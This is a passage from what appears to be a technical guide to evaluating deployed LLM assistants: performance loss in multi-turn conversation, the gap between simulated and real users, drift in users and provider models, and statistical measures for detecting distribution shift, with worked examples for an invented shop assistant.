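Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than with the complete instructions. As a control, Laban and Hayashi put all the pieces into one message as a list, and scores stayed at 95.1% of the original, so the rewording explains little of the loss. They ran each instruction ten times and found that a model's best results fell by only 16%, while the gap between its best and worst results more than doubled. The models could often still do the task, but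 much less reliably.

The researchers acknowledge that releasing an instruction one piece at a time can seem "unrealistic and adversarial", but in a smaller experiment with two models, splitting it into just two pieces was enough to cause the problem. The test was lenient in one respect, because the simulated user had always supplied everything necessary by the end. The 39% measures how sensitive these models were to the form of a request. The loss in a particular product also depends on how many of its users give instructions in pieces.

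Newer models still do worse in conversation than on single messages, but the size of the drop varies. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, had simulated users add details, revise them and switch tasks. After six such changes, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on arithmetic, but only from 86% to 80% on a software engineering test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro lost two points. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examined systems that retrieve documents and found at least one model that kept nearly all of its single-message performance. The training method in *Found in Conversation* (2026) recovered 75–100% of the loss. A team therefore can't assume a standard drop and has to test its own model in conversation.

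Some evidence also comes from real questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses patients' own follow-up questions, GPT-5's average score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones. Some of that drop may be because follow-up questions are harder.

### Simulated users compared with real ones

Most simulated users are assistant models instructed to act as a person. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, argued that assistants imitate users poorly because their training rewards thorough, tidy and cooperative writing. They instead trained a model, UserLM-8b, to produce the user's side of 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations. UserLM-8b then played the user in 65 mathematics and programming tasks, ten times each, with GPT-4o as the assistant. GPT-4o scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did.

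The researchers concluded that realistic users are harder to serve. UserLM-8b varied its wording and pace more, but it conveyed only about 76% of the necessary information, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. An assistant can't solve a problem if the user never mentions a required fact, so some of the 17-point drop may reflect a faulty simulator. Gul and colleagues, an overlapping team, later measured how often conversations both stayed on task and passed as human. The rate was 13.0% for UserLM-8b, 46.2% for their new simulator and 80.2% for real conversations.

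Comparisons with real people support half of the original argument. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 airline and retail tasks, using the same customer-service agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as users, reaching 77.8%, because these models volunteered information and rarely complained. It did worse with UserLM-8b and three other specialised simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor role-playing rather than greater realism.

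No fixed correction would remove these errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the model that simulated the user moved an agent's success rate from 67% to 76%. They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the tasks. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate had been 60%. Part of the rise from zero to 30.8% may be chance, since the researchers chose those tasks because all five simulated attempts had failed. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English, with an average error of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English.

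Simulators can do better in a narrower setting. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four annotators compared real and simulated users of coding agents and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a simulated conversation that looks real to a reader may still be easier for the agent than a real one.

The choice of simulator also matters in training. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise identical assistants against different simulated users and had 283 people compare the results. The assistant trained with a role-playing model beat the untrained version only 51% of the time, while the one trained with a simulator built from real users' messages beat it 58% of the time.

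Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

### Tests that are unrepresentative on purpose

A representative sample can easily miss rare failures. If an assistant gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing an example. A team that suspects the failure can write 200 prompts designed to provoke it and may find it in an afternoon. If the failure is severe, knowing that it can happen may be enough to delay a release.

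*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) takes this approach by having simulated users steer the conversation towards hidden adversarial goals. Hard prompts also help distinguish between good models that all handle ordinary requests well. WildBench, which Suh and colleagues used in their study, consists of 1,024 difficult requests from real users, and its ranking of models closely matches one based on people's votes.

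Neither kind of test measures how often the system fails in live use. If 30% of adversarial prompts succeed, the live failure rate still depends on how often users send similar prompts, which is better measured with replayed traffic. A team can avoid this problem by sampling its hard cases from the logs with known probabilities, because it can then weight the results to match how often such cases occur in live traffic.

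| Test set | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Random sample of live traffic | How often does the system fail for its current users? |
| Traffic held out from a filter | What does the filter block, and how much of that is a mistake? |
| Hard or adversarial prompts | Can a particular failure happen, and which model resists it best? |
| The same tasks in one message and in several | Does the form of a request change the result? |
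| Simulated users | Which versions merit a trial with people? |
| Recruited people with set tasks | Do people get what they need from the system? |

A team can't answer any of these questions with a score that averages different kinds of test together. Suppose the shop's assistant gets 80% right on 500 sampled conversations and 40% on 100 adversarial prompts, for a combined score of 73%. If the team adds another 100 adversarial prompts of the same difficulty, the score falls to 69%, although neither the assistant nor its customers have changed.

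## Users and conditions that change after the data are collected

A random sample of live traffic represents a system's users only as they were when the team took it. If the shop's team samples conversations in March and launches its assistant in September, the test set is already six months old at launch. Drift (change over time) may have made the test score misleading, even if the sample was representative in March.

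### Patterns of drift

- **Sudden change** begins at a particular moment. WildChat is a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found huge spikes in its traffic from about September 2024, when programs began sending large numbers of prompts built from identical templates.
- **Gradual change** happens as a new pattern becomes more common and an old one fades. According to Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds*, the non-work share of ChatGPT conversations rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later.
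- **Seasonal change** follows the calendar. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) gives the example of fraud patterns that spike around Black Friday each year.
- **Recurring change** brings back an earlier pattern, with or without a fixed date. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, report that they suspended one of their two chatbots from July to October 2023 for lack of budget. Its traffic disappeared from the data and later returned.

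Surveys usually treat seasonal change as a type of recurring change. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) lists holiday spending as recurring change, and *The Window Dilemma* (2026) does the same with the difference between workday and weekend use of public transport. Some surveys also separate incremental change, which passes through intermediate stages, from gradual change. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model of electricity demand, which can fail as the climate changes and renewable energy spreads.

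The pattern of change determines which comparison will reveal it. Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls by half a percentage point a week and the team grades 1,000 answers each week. Chance moves each weekly score by about two points either way, so the drop is hard to see from one week to the next, but after 20 weeks it adds up to ten points. Comparing each week with a fixed starting point would show the decline. If the change is seasonal, this comparison gives a false alarm every November, and the same week of the previous year is a better baseline.

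### Testing on later data

The simplest safeguard is to test a model on data from after its training period, since a random holdout comes from that same period. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025), a case study on reducing false alarms, describes a dataset that had drifted over time, although it looked like an ordinary table with no time order. A random split, which seemed natural for such a table, would have given unrealistic results. The study recommends checking for such drift before modelling, or at least using the most recent data as the test set.

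The choice of split can also change which model looks best, so a team that chooses its model on a random split may choose the wrong one. *TabReD* (2024) compared several types of model on random and time-based splits of the same sizes. Scores were lower on later data, the ranking of the models changed, and the lead of XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees, shrank.

Zinkevich warns that the average click rate may vary from day to day, so he suggests checking how often the model scores a clicked item above an unclicked one, which should remain fairly stable.

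The size of the drop measures how fast the model ages, provided the team allows for months that are harder for any model. In this invented example, the team trains one model on data from January to June and leaves it alone. It also trains a fresh model each month on all the data so far:

| Test data | Accuracy of the June model | Accuracy of a model trained up to the previous month |
|---|---|---|
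| Random holdout, January–June | 91% | |
| July | 89% | 89% |
| August | 87% | 88% |
| September | 84% | 88% |

By September, the model trained in June scores seven points below its holdout result. A newly trained model also falls three points below that result, so retraining would have recovered only the other four points, which were lost because the June model was out of date.

Zinkevich advises teams to measure how much quality drops when a model is a day, a week or a quarter old, because this determines how closely they need to monitor it. Most advertising systems need daily updates because new advertisements arrive every day. At Google Play, failing to update the search model can do harm in under a month. Some models for the What's Hot page could be updated much less often because they did not use the identity of individual posts.

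*TabReD* supports time-based test sets, but *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that models generally did worse when developers also split the training data by time from the validation data, which they use to choose settings. The paper examines two possible explanations, that the training data stop too early and that the validation period favours the wrong settings. Once a team has measured the drop in performance, it can avoid the first problem by retraining on all its data, including the test period.

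A team that doesn't train a model can use the same safeguard. The shop's developers can adjust their instructions using conversations up to 31 March, then stop changing them and grade the assistant on conversations from April.

### New users and changing habits

The population of chatbot users has changed quickly. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose names it could classify, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Search Engine Journal reports that, among languages with over a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest increases in active users in June 2026.

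If a system is less accurate for new users than for established ones, its overall accuracy falls as new users make up more of the traffic, even if nobody changes how they write.

Existing users may also change their habits. They are often expected to write longer and more specific prompts as they gain experience. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, saw signs of this in WildChat, where later prompts tended to be longer and contain more instructions about format. However, they read only 30 pairs of prompts for this comparison and deliberately paired early prompts typical of their period with later ones that were not.

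One of their later examples uses a template that asks the model to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Hicke and Tomlinson found 145,547 conversations with this template in a larger version of WildChat, so the example may show that a template had spread rather than that people had learned to write differently.

Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, found a change in the opposite direction. They compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from publicly shared conversations. Among requests to perform a task, the proportion that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. For example, more users pasted in an essay without saying what they wanted done with it. Part of the fall came from a larger share of follow-up messages such as "Try again", but the proportion also fell among opening messages, from 67.6% to 55.4%. A preliminary sample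 from an online community interested in prompt-writing showed the reverse trend, so the direction may depend on who is writing.

Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024, so they could tell whether individuals had changed or different people had joined, which Šekrst and Karlić could not. They estimated the complexity of messages from sentence length and found that it rose by only 6–10% for a typical individual. The change across all users was about three times as large and came mainly from new users who wrote differently from the start.

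Users of different products also change in different ways. Copilot users narrowed the range of tasks they attempted by roughly 10–30%. ChatGPT users tried twice as many different tasks after six months, according to OpenAI data reported by Search Engine Journal. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of chat histories donated by participants, also found that people used ChatGPT for more diverse topics over time.

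A team can group its logs by the date each user joined to find out whether newer users behave differently or all users have changed. If each group stays much the same but later groups differ from earlier ones, the test set needs more conversations from newer users. If every group changes together, older conversations are out of date for everyone.

### When the provider changes the model

The same prompt can also start to produce different answers because the provider has changed the model. Providers do this to improve safety, cut costs or update their infrastructure, often without notice, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026). Like Anthropic's serving bugs, this changes the system rather than the data, but it also makes old test scores unreliable.

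In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often such changes happen. They monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a particular model) at ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and asked for one token in reply. They also requested log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each of several possible tokens.

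These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers compared the average over 24 requests with that of the next 24 and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual variation. They found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero at three providers, including OpenAI. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and many companies host.

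No provider confirmed a change. Two of the companies the researchers contacted declined to give details, and two did not reply. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, or show whether the answers got worse. It costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. But it needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output. It looks for inputs on which even a tiny change to the model greatly alters the answers, and costs a thirtieth as much as other methods.

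An application team can also keep a fixed set of prompts and run it through the live endpoint every day. If scores on these prompts fall, the model or its settings have probably changed. If the scores hold steady while the quality of live answers falls, a change in the users or their circumstances is the more likely cause.

In WildChat, the chatbot's messages were toxic more often than the users' messages in April and May 2023. The chatbot's rate then fell sharply, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to OpenAI's model update of 27 June.

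### The WildChat data

Zhao and colleagues collected WildChat by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chatbots to people who agreed to share their conversations. The first full release contains about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, each with the time and the user's approximate location and hashed IP address. These details let researchers split the data by time, place and user, which few public collections allow.

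Hicke and Tomlinson found that the dataset's users resembled the most active Copilot users more than typical ones, possibly because they had to find the chatbots on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Conversations built from common templates make up 39% of an expanded version of the dataset that runs to July 2025.

Many of those came after the first release, but that release also contains near-copies. When Naous and colleagues removed them from its 478,498 English conversations, 384,336 remained. To limit near-copies, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) keeps at most five prompts that begin with the same 100 characters.

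### What mismatched prompts cost

Seegmiller and Preum used WildChat to test how much a model suffers when its training prompts differ from those it later receives. They took the first message and answer from each English conversation and divided the data in three ways:

- **Time:** twelve periods of equal size, which they call months. They trained on earlier periods and tested on a later one.
- **User group:** eight groups, based on when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day.
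- **Place:** nine cities, states or regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo.

The researchers combined training and test groups into 192 settings. They trained three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 models. In each setting, they compared the mismatched model with an "oracle", the same base model trained on data from the test group. Both answered the same 100 prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

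They also compared the training and test prompts using the MAUVE score, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two collections of text are alike. Random samples from the whole dataset scored 0.96.

| What differed | Settings | Average MAUVE score | Mismatched model lost | Mismatched model won | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 64 | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 56 | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
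| Place | 72 | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

(The outcomes add up to 97–98%. For user groups, the paper gives the loss rate as both 87% and 88%.)

Seegmiller and Preum summarise these results as large performance drops, with a "73% average loss". That figure is the average share of comparisons that the mismatched models lost, not a 73% fall in quality. If a judge rated every answer from one model 8.0 out of 10 and every answer from another 8.1, the first model would lose every comparison even though its ratings were only about 1% lower. Across time, the mismatched models lost only slightly more often than they won, with the oracle winning about 54% of the comparisons when ties are excluded.

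The distance between prompts did not predict the loss rate across the three kinds of split. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different time periods, yet the loss rate was about twice as high. Prompts from different places were far less alike than those from different user groups, but the loss rate was almost the same. The study's three other distance measures ranked the splits in the same order as MAUVE, so the mismatch is not specific to MAUVE.

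Distance was more informative within one kind of split. Both the loss rate and the distance tended to rise with the gap between training and test periods. The model trained on prompts from Tokyo did relatively well on those from California, losing 77% of comparisons with a MAUVE score of 0.54. The splits across time had the same average score but a loss rate of 44%. A team therefore can't assume that a MAUVE threshold that works for changes over time will also work for a new group of users.

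Part of the contrast between time and the other splits comes from the study's design. All the oracle's training data came from the test group when the split was by user group or place, but when the split was by time, the data came from every period up to and including the test period. When the test used the last of the twelve periods, only about a twelfth of the oracle's 10,000 training examples came from that period, and the rest came from periods that the mismatched model might also have learned from. This reduced the oracle's advantage, so the 44% probably understates the benefit of training on data from the right period.

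User groups and places are easier to compare, though the training sets for places had 5,000 examples instead of 10,000. The loss rate also could not rise much with distance, because so few wins were left to lose in either case.

The quality of the training answers could also have affected the results. These answers came from several OpenAI models, and from January 2024 most of WildChat's conversations used GPT-4 rather than GPT-3.5. An oracle trained on newer data may have learned from better answers as well as more relevant prompts. Answer quality can't explain the results for user groups or places, because the researchers tested every pair in both directions. If one group had better answers, its model would win in both directions, and the average loss rate would stay near 50%.

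Templates are a more serious concern. The researchers kept the test prompts out of the oracle's training data, but prompts that share a template and differ in details count as different prompts. One heavy user's template could appear in both sets, so the oracle would have trained on near-copies of test prompts. Seegmiller and Preum found the same template several times in the small sample they read from high-volume users. Such an advantage is plausible because a win rate of 1–2% is surprisingly low for models that share a base and differ only in a light round of training. Repeating the experiment with near-copies removed and each user's prompts kept in either the training set or the test set would show how much of the loss remains.

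Language may account for some of the difference in the data between places. The data were supposed to be in English, but one of the published examples from Paris is in French.

The experiment drew on a pool of about 479,000 prompts. The abstract's figure of 4.68 million training prompts counts the same data again for each setting and base model. The three base models are small, and GPT-4o was the only judge. The study measures the effect of training on the wrong prompts, so its loss rates don't apply directly to a team that uses a provider's finished model. Such a team would have to grade its own system's answers for each group of users to find out whether any group is badly served.

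## Measuring the distance between development and production data

Grading answers for every group of users takes time and money. A team already has its live inputs, so it can first compare them with its development inputs and grade answers only where the two differ. The comparison is simplest for data in tables, where every case has the same features, such as request type, country or order value.

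### The common procedure

Surveys such as *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) and *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describe broadly the same procedure. For the shop's assistant, it has five steps:

1. **Reference sample.** The team takes its development data, in this case the test set.
2. **Recent window.** It takes the live requests from a recent period, such as the past week.
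3. **Summary.** It reduces each collection to a few numbers, such as the share of each type of request.
4. **Distance or test.** It calculates how far apart the two summaries are.
5. **Threshold.** It decides how large a difference calls for action.

The threshold has to allow for chance, because even two random samples of the same traffic differ a little. *Learning under Concept Drift* points out that without this allowance, the calculated distance is meaningless for detecting drift.

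The reference sample can stay fixed, slide forward in time or keep growing, according to *Suitability of Different Metric Choices for Concept Drift Detection* (2022). To find out whether a test score still applies, a team needs a fixed reference consisting of the data the score was computed on. A sliding reference, such as the previous week's data, reveals sudden changes but can miss slow ones.

The length of the recent window matters too. *The Window Dilemma* notes that fast drift calls for a small window and slow drift for a larger one. Suppose the share of legal questions jumps from 5% to 15% overnight. A day later, a ten-day window shows only 6%, while a one-day window shows the full 15%. But at 40 requests a day, 15% is six legal questions instead of the usual two, which could be chance. A team can run a short and a long window side by side.

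### Distances between two sets of shares

Category i has share qᵢ in the development data and pᵢ in production. The shop's test set has 50% billing, 30% delivery, 15% returns and 5% legal requests, while its live traffic has 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%, in the same order.

**L-infinity distance** is the largest change in any one share:

L∞ = max |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Billing's share of traffic fell by ten percentage points and legal's rose by ten, so the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any category's share, is 0.10. The measure is easy to explain, but it ignores how many shares changed. If ten categories each gained two points and ten others each lost two, L∞ would be only 0.02, even though a fifth of the traffic had moved between categories.

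**The population stability index** (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit models, adds up the changes in all categories:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For the shop, billing contributes −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.02 and legal contributes 0.10 × ln(3) = 0.11, for a total of about 0.13. Both shares moved by ten points, but legal contributes five times as much because its share tripled. This weighting is useful if rare categories matter. However, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) point out in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that the index is infinite if a category is empty on one side. A single production request about gift cards would make it infinite if the test set contained none.

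**Jensen–Shannon distance** avoids that problem by comparing each set of shares with their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JS divergence = ½ Σ qᵢ · log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ pᵢ · log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

The distance is the square root of this divergence. Both run from 0, for identical shares, to 1, for samples with no category in common. The shop's average shares are 45%, 30%, 15% and 10%. The two sums come to 0.026 and 0.020, so the divergence is about 0.023 and the distance about 0.15. A team that copies a threshold from another tool has to check whether that tool reports the divergence or the distance.

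### Distances for numbers and for whole cases

All three measures also work for numbers, such as order values, if the team first groups them into ranges. The result then depends on where it draws the boundaries. The **Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** needs no ranges. For every value v, it takes the share of each sample at or below v, and its statistic is the largest gap between those two shares:

D = max |F_prod(v) − F_dev(v)|

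If 30% of the test messages have ten words or fewer, compared with 65% of live messages, then D is at least 0.35. The test relies on the values having an order. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that this makes it awkward for categorical data, such as whether a customer applied for credit in a branch, online or by phone.

Testing one feature at a time can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose half of all requests come from phones and half are complaints. If all the complaints come from phones in the development data but from desktop computers in production, both shares are still 50%. Two other methods can detect such a change because they compare whole cases.

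**Maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) starts from a function k that gives the similarity of any two cases:

MMD² = average k(dev, dev′) + average k(live, live′) − 2 × average k(dev, live)

If the samples come from the same distribution, two cases from different samples are on average as similar as two from the same sample, and the result is close to zero. The simplest choice of k is 1 for two requests of the same type and 0 otherwise. Two random test requests from the shop then match 36.5% of the time, two live requests 29.5%, and a test request and a live request 32%, so MMD² = 0.365 + 0.295 − 0.64 = 0.02. For cases with many features, k usually falls smoothly as the feature values move apart. To judge whether the result could be due to chance, a program repeatedly shuffles the cases between the two samples and recalculates MMD².

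A **classifier trained to tell the samples apart** can also measure the difference. The team labels each case "development" or "production", trains a model on half of them and tests it on the rest. It should first remove dates and record numbers, since they can reveal which sample a case came from. If the model does no better than chance, the test has found no difference. For the shop, a classifier that uses only the request type can be right at most 55% of the time, by guessing "development" for billing and "production" for legal. That is clearly better than chance on 1,000 held-out cases, but not on 100. The team can then read the cases that the classifier rated most likely to be from production.

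### Statistical tests and sample size

A distance measures the size of a difference, and a significance test measures how surprising that difference would be if nothing had changed. For shares, the usual choice is Pearson's chi-square test. With n live requests, its statistic is

X² = n · Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ

For the shop, the sum is 0.01/0.50 + 0.01/0.05 = 0.22, so X² is 0.22 times the number of requests. If nothing had changed, X² for four categories would exceed 11.34 only 1% of the time. At that threshold, the test would miss the shift with 30 requests, where X² is 6.6, but flag the same shift with 100, where X² is 22.

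In very large samples, almost any difference is statistically significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers in each sample, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a 0.15% probability of a difference this large if nothing had changed. Few banks would rebuild a model because of such a small change.

With still more data, far smaller changes trigger the chi-square test. Suppose a much larger service has the same development shares as the shop and receives 100 million requests, and its live shares match except that 10,000 requests have moved from billing to legal. No share differs by more than 0.01 percentage points, yet X² is again 22 and the test raises an alarm. Such small changes hardly affect the L-infinity distance, which is only 0.0001, and its threshold is simply the largest change in any share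 that the team will accept.

In small samples, however, L-infinity can be large by chance alone. With 100 requests a day and no change in the traffic, at least one of the shop's four shares would differ from its development value by ten points or more on about 9% of days. With 1,000 requests a day, this would almost never happen. A team with little traffic can therefore raise an alarm only when a change is both large enough to matter and unlikely to be due to chance.

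Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a way to check whether any of these distances could be due to chance. A program draws n simulated requests at random using the development shares, calculates the distance, and repeats this many thousands of times. The threshold for a sample of n requests is the distance that only 1% of the simulated results exceed.

### Where the customary cut-offs come from

Many teams instead use fixed cut-offs for the stability index. They do nothing below 0.10, investigate from 0.10 to 0.25, and consider rebuilding the model above 0.25. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace these numbers to Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring, which also gave the index its name. They call the cut-offs arbitrary because Lewis didn't tie them to a particular size of shift or to the effects of chance. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical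 properties of the population stability index*, also object that people use the cut-offs without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss changes.

If the development and production data differ only by chance, the index multiplied by the number of cases approximately follows a chi-square distribution, whose mean is the number of categories minus one. With ten categories and 50 cases, the index averages about 9/50 = 0.18, which is high enough to warrant an investigation. With 5,000 cases, it averages about 0.002.

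Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes. With ten equal categories, 50 cases and no change, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of the datasets. With 500 cases and a real shift equal to an index of 0.10, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03%. The false alarms at 50 cases are a clear fault. The low rate at 500 cases is less serious, since Lewis's rule recommends only an investigation for a shift of that size.

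Their own replacement uses the chi-square sum without the factor n, which is 0.22 for the shop. Its thresholds depend on the sample size and a tolerance, the largest change in any share that the team accepts. However, their recommended formula lowers the tolerance as the sample grows, from 4 percentage points for 50 cases in five categories to 0.15 points for 10,000 cases in twenty. In one of their examples, a sample of 10,000 borrowers gets a red light although no category differs from its expected 5% by more than 0.72 points. The method controls for chance, but a team still has to decide whether such a small change matters.

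Current software still uses fixed cut-offs. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* gives 0.1 for a moderate difference and 0.2 for a severe one. It also states that the index tends to rise with sample size, but when the population is stable, the index tends to fall as samples grow.

BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, has a built-in function for comparing a model's training data with its live data. By default, it uses L-infinity for categories and Jensen–Shannon divergence for numbers, with a threshold of 0.3 for both, according to Google Cloud's *The ML.VALIDATE_DATA_SKEW function*. Legal questions would have to rise from 5% to more than 35% of the shop's traffic to trigger an alarm. Users can set a lower threshold for each column. The function leaves a column out of any Jensen–Shannon comparison if its data type has changed, so users should also check that no column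 is missing from the results. The function does not support models that BigQuery reaches remotely, including language models, so the shop would have to make the comparison itself.

The verdict on the shop's shift depends on the method:

| Measure | Value for the shop | Cut-off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.10 | 0.3 (BigQuery default) | No alarm |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.02 | 0.3 (BigQuery option for categories) | No alarm |
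| Stability index | 0.13 | 0.10 and 0.25 (Lewis) | Investigate |
| Chi-square, 30 requests | 6.6 | 11.34 (1% level) | No alarm |
| Chi-square, 100 requests | 22 | 11.34 (1% level) | Alarm |

None of these cut-offs accounts for how well the assistant handles each type of request. Moving ten percentage points of traffic from delivery to returns would also give an L-infinity distance of 0.10, although the assistant is equally accurate on both. A team can set better thresholds by working out which changes in the mix would lower the assistant's test score unacceptably. The shop would then set a tight limit on legal questions and a loose one on returns. Even a well-chosen limit for one kind of change may not work for another, since the changes with larger distances in the WildChat experiments were not always the more damaging ones.

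### Comparisons of detectors

In *Failing Loudly*, an influential early study, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods for detecting differences between datasets. They took two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects, and altered the test sets by, for example, rotating images, adding noise or removing examples of one class. They then recorded how often each method detected the change at the 5% significance level. Most of the methods compressed the images first, because images contain too many numbers to test directly.

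| New images available | Existing classifier's outputs, Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests | MMD on compressed images | Classifier trained to tell the samples apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 20% | 1% |
| 100 | 47% | 43% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 61% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 79% | not run | 67% |

The best method overall took the probabilities that an existing image classifier assigned to each class and ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for each class. A team that already has a classifier can get these probabilities without training another model. The size of the change affected detection more than the choice of method did. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large changes and only 14% of small ones.

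The tests also flagged harmless differences, such as a shift between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which people usually treat as random samples of the same data. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues suggested labelling the cases that look most typical of the new data and checking the model's accuracy on those. They report that this required labelling only a hundredth to a thousandth of the sample. However, this check measures accuracy on the most unusual cases, which can be much lower than overall accuracy.

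Later work on tabular data gives a different ranking. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) used census records with 14 features and gradually changed only one, age. With 200 records a day and the largest change, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift. A classifier did so on at most 46%, and MMD with its default settings detected almost no drift. One likely reason is that MMD compares whole records, so 13 unchanged features can mask the change in the other one. Rotating an image, in contrast, changes many pixel values at once.

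Singh also simulated 30 days without drift. With a cut-off of 0.2, the stability index raised a false alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on 29 days when each had 100, and on 1.6 days on average when each had 200.

### Many features and many days

When the data has not changed, a test at the 1% level gives a false alarm once in a hundred runs on average. If a team tests 20 independent features every day, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18% a day. Over 30 days, the team should expect six false alarms.

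The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Testing each of the 20 features at 0.05% keeps the chance of any false alarm below about 1% a day. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. The chi-square threshold for the shop's four categories rises from 11.34 to 17.73, so the shift in request types needs 81 requests to trigger an alarm instead of 52.

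Singh reports that the correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results show the same counts with and without it. For the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, both counts are also well below the 1.5 alarms that a single uncorrected test at the 5% level would produce on average in 30 days. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the correction helps.

Correcting for the number of features does not correct for repeating the test every day. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one is about 26% in a month and 97% in a year. The team cannot simply divide the significance threshold by the number of days as well, because monitoring has no planned end.

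### Sequential detection

Sequential methods update a running total after each request and raise an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends them for deployed language models. The total can track any score, such as the rate of refusals or user corrections. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay before the team learns of a real change. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, which is the average number of requests before an alarm if nothing has changed.

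Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, explain one such method as a series of bets that the data have changed. Before each request arrives, the monitor chooses a function f that should be larger after the change than before it. The return on the bet, r, is the value of f for the new request minus its average over a calibration set, a sample from before any change. The running total M then becomes

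M_new = (M_old + 1) · (1 + λ·r)

The number λ limits how much the monitor bets. The added 1 gives it a new unit of money to bet at each request, because the change could begin at any time.

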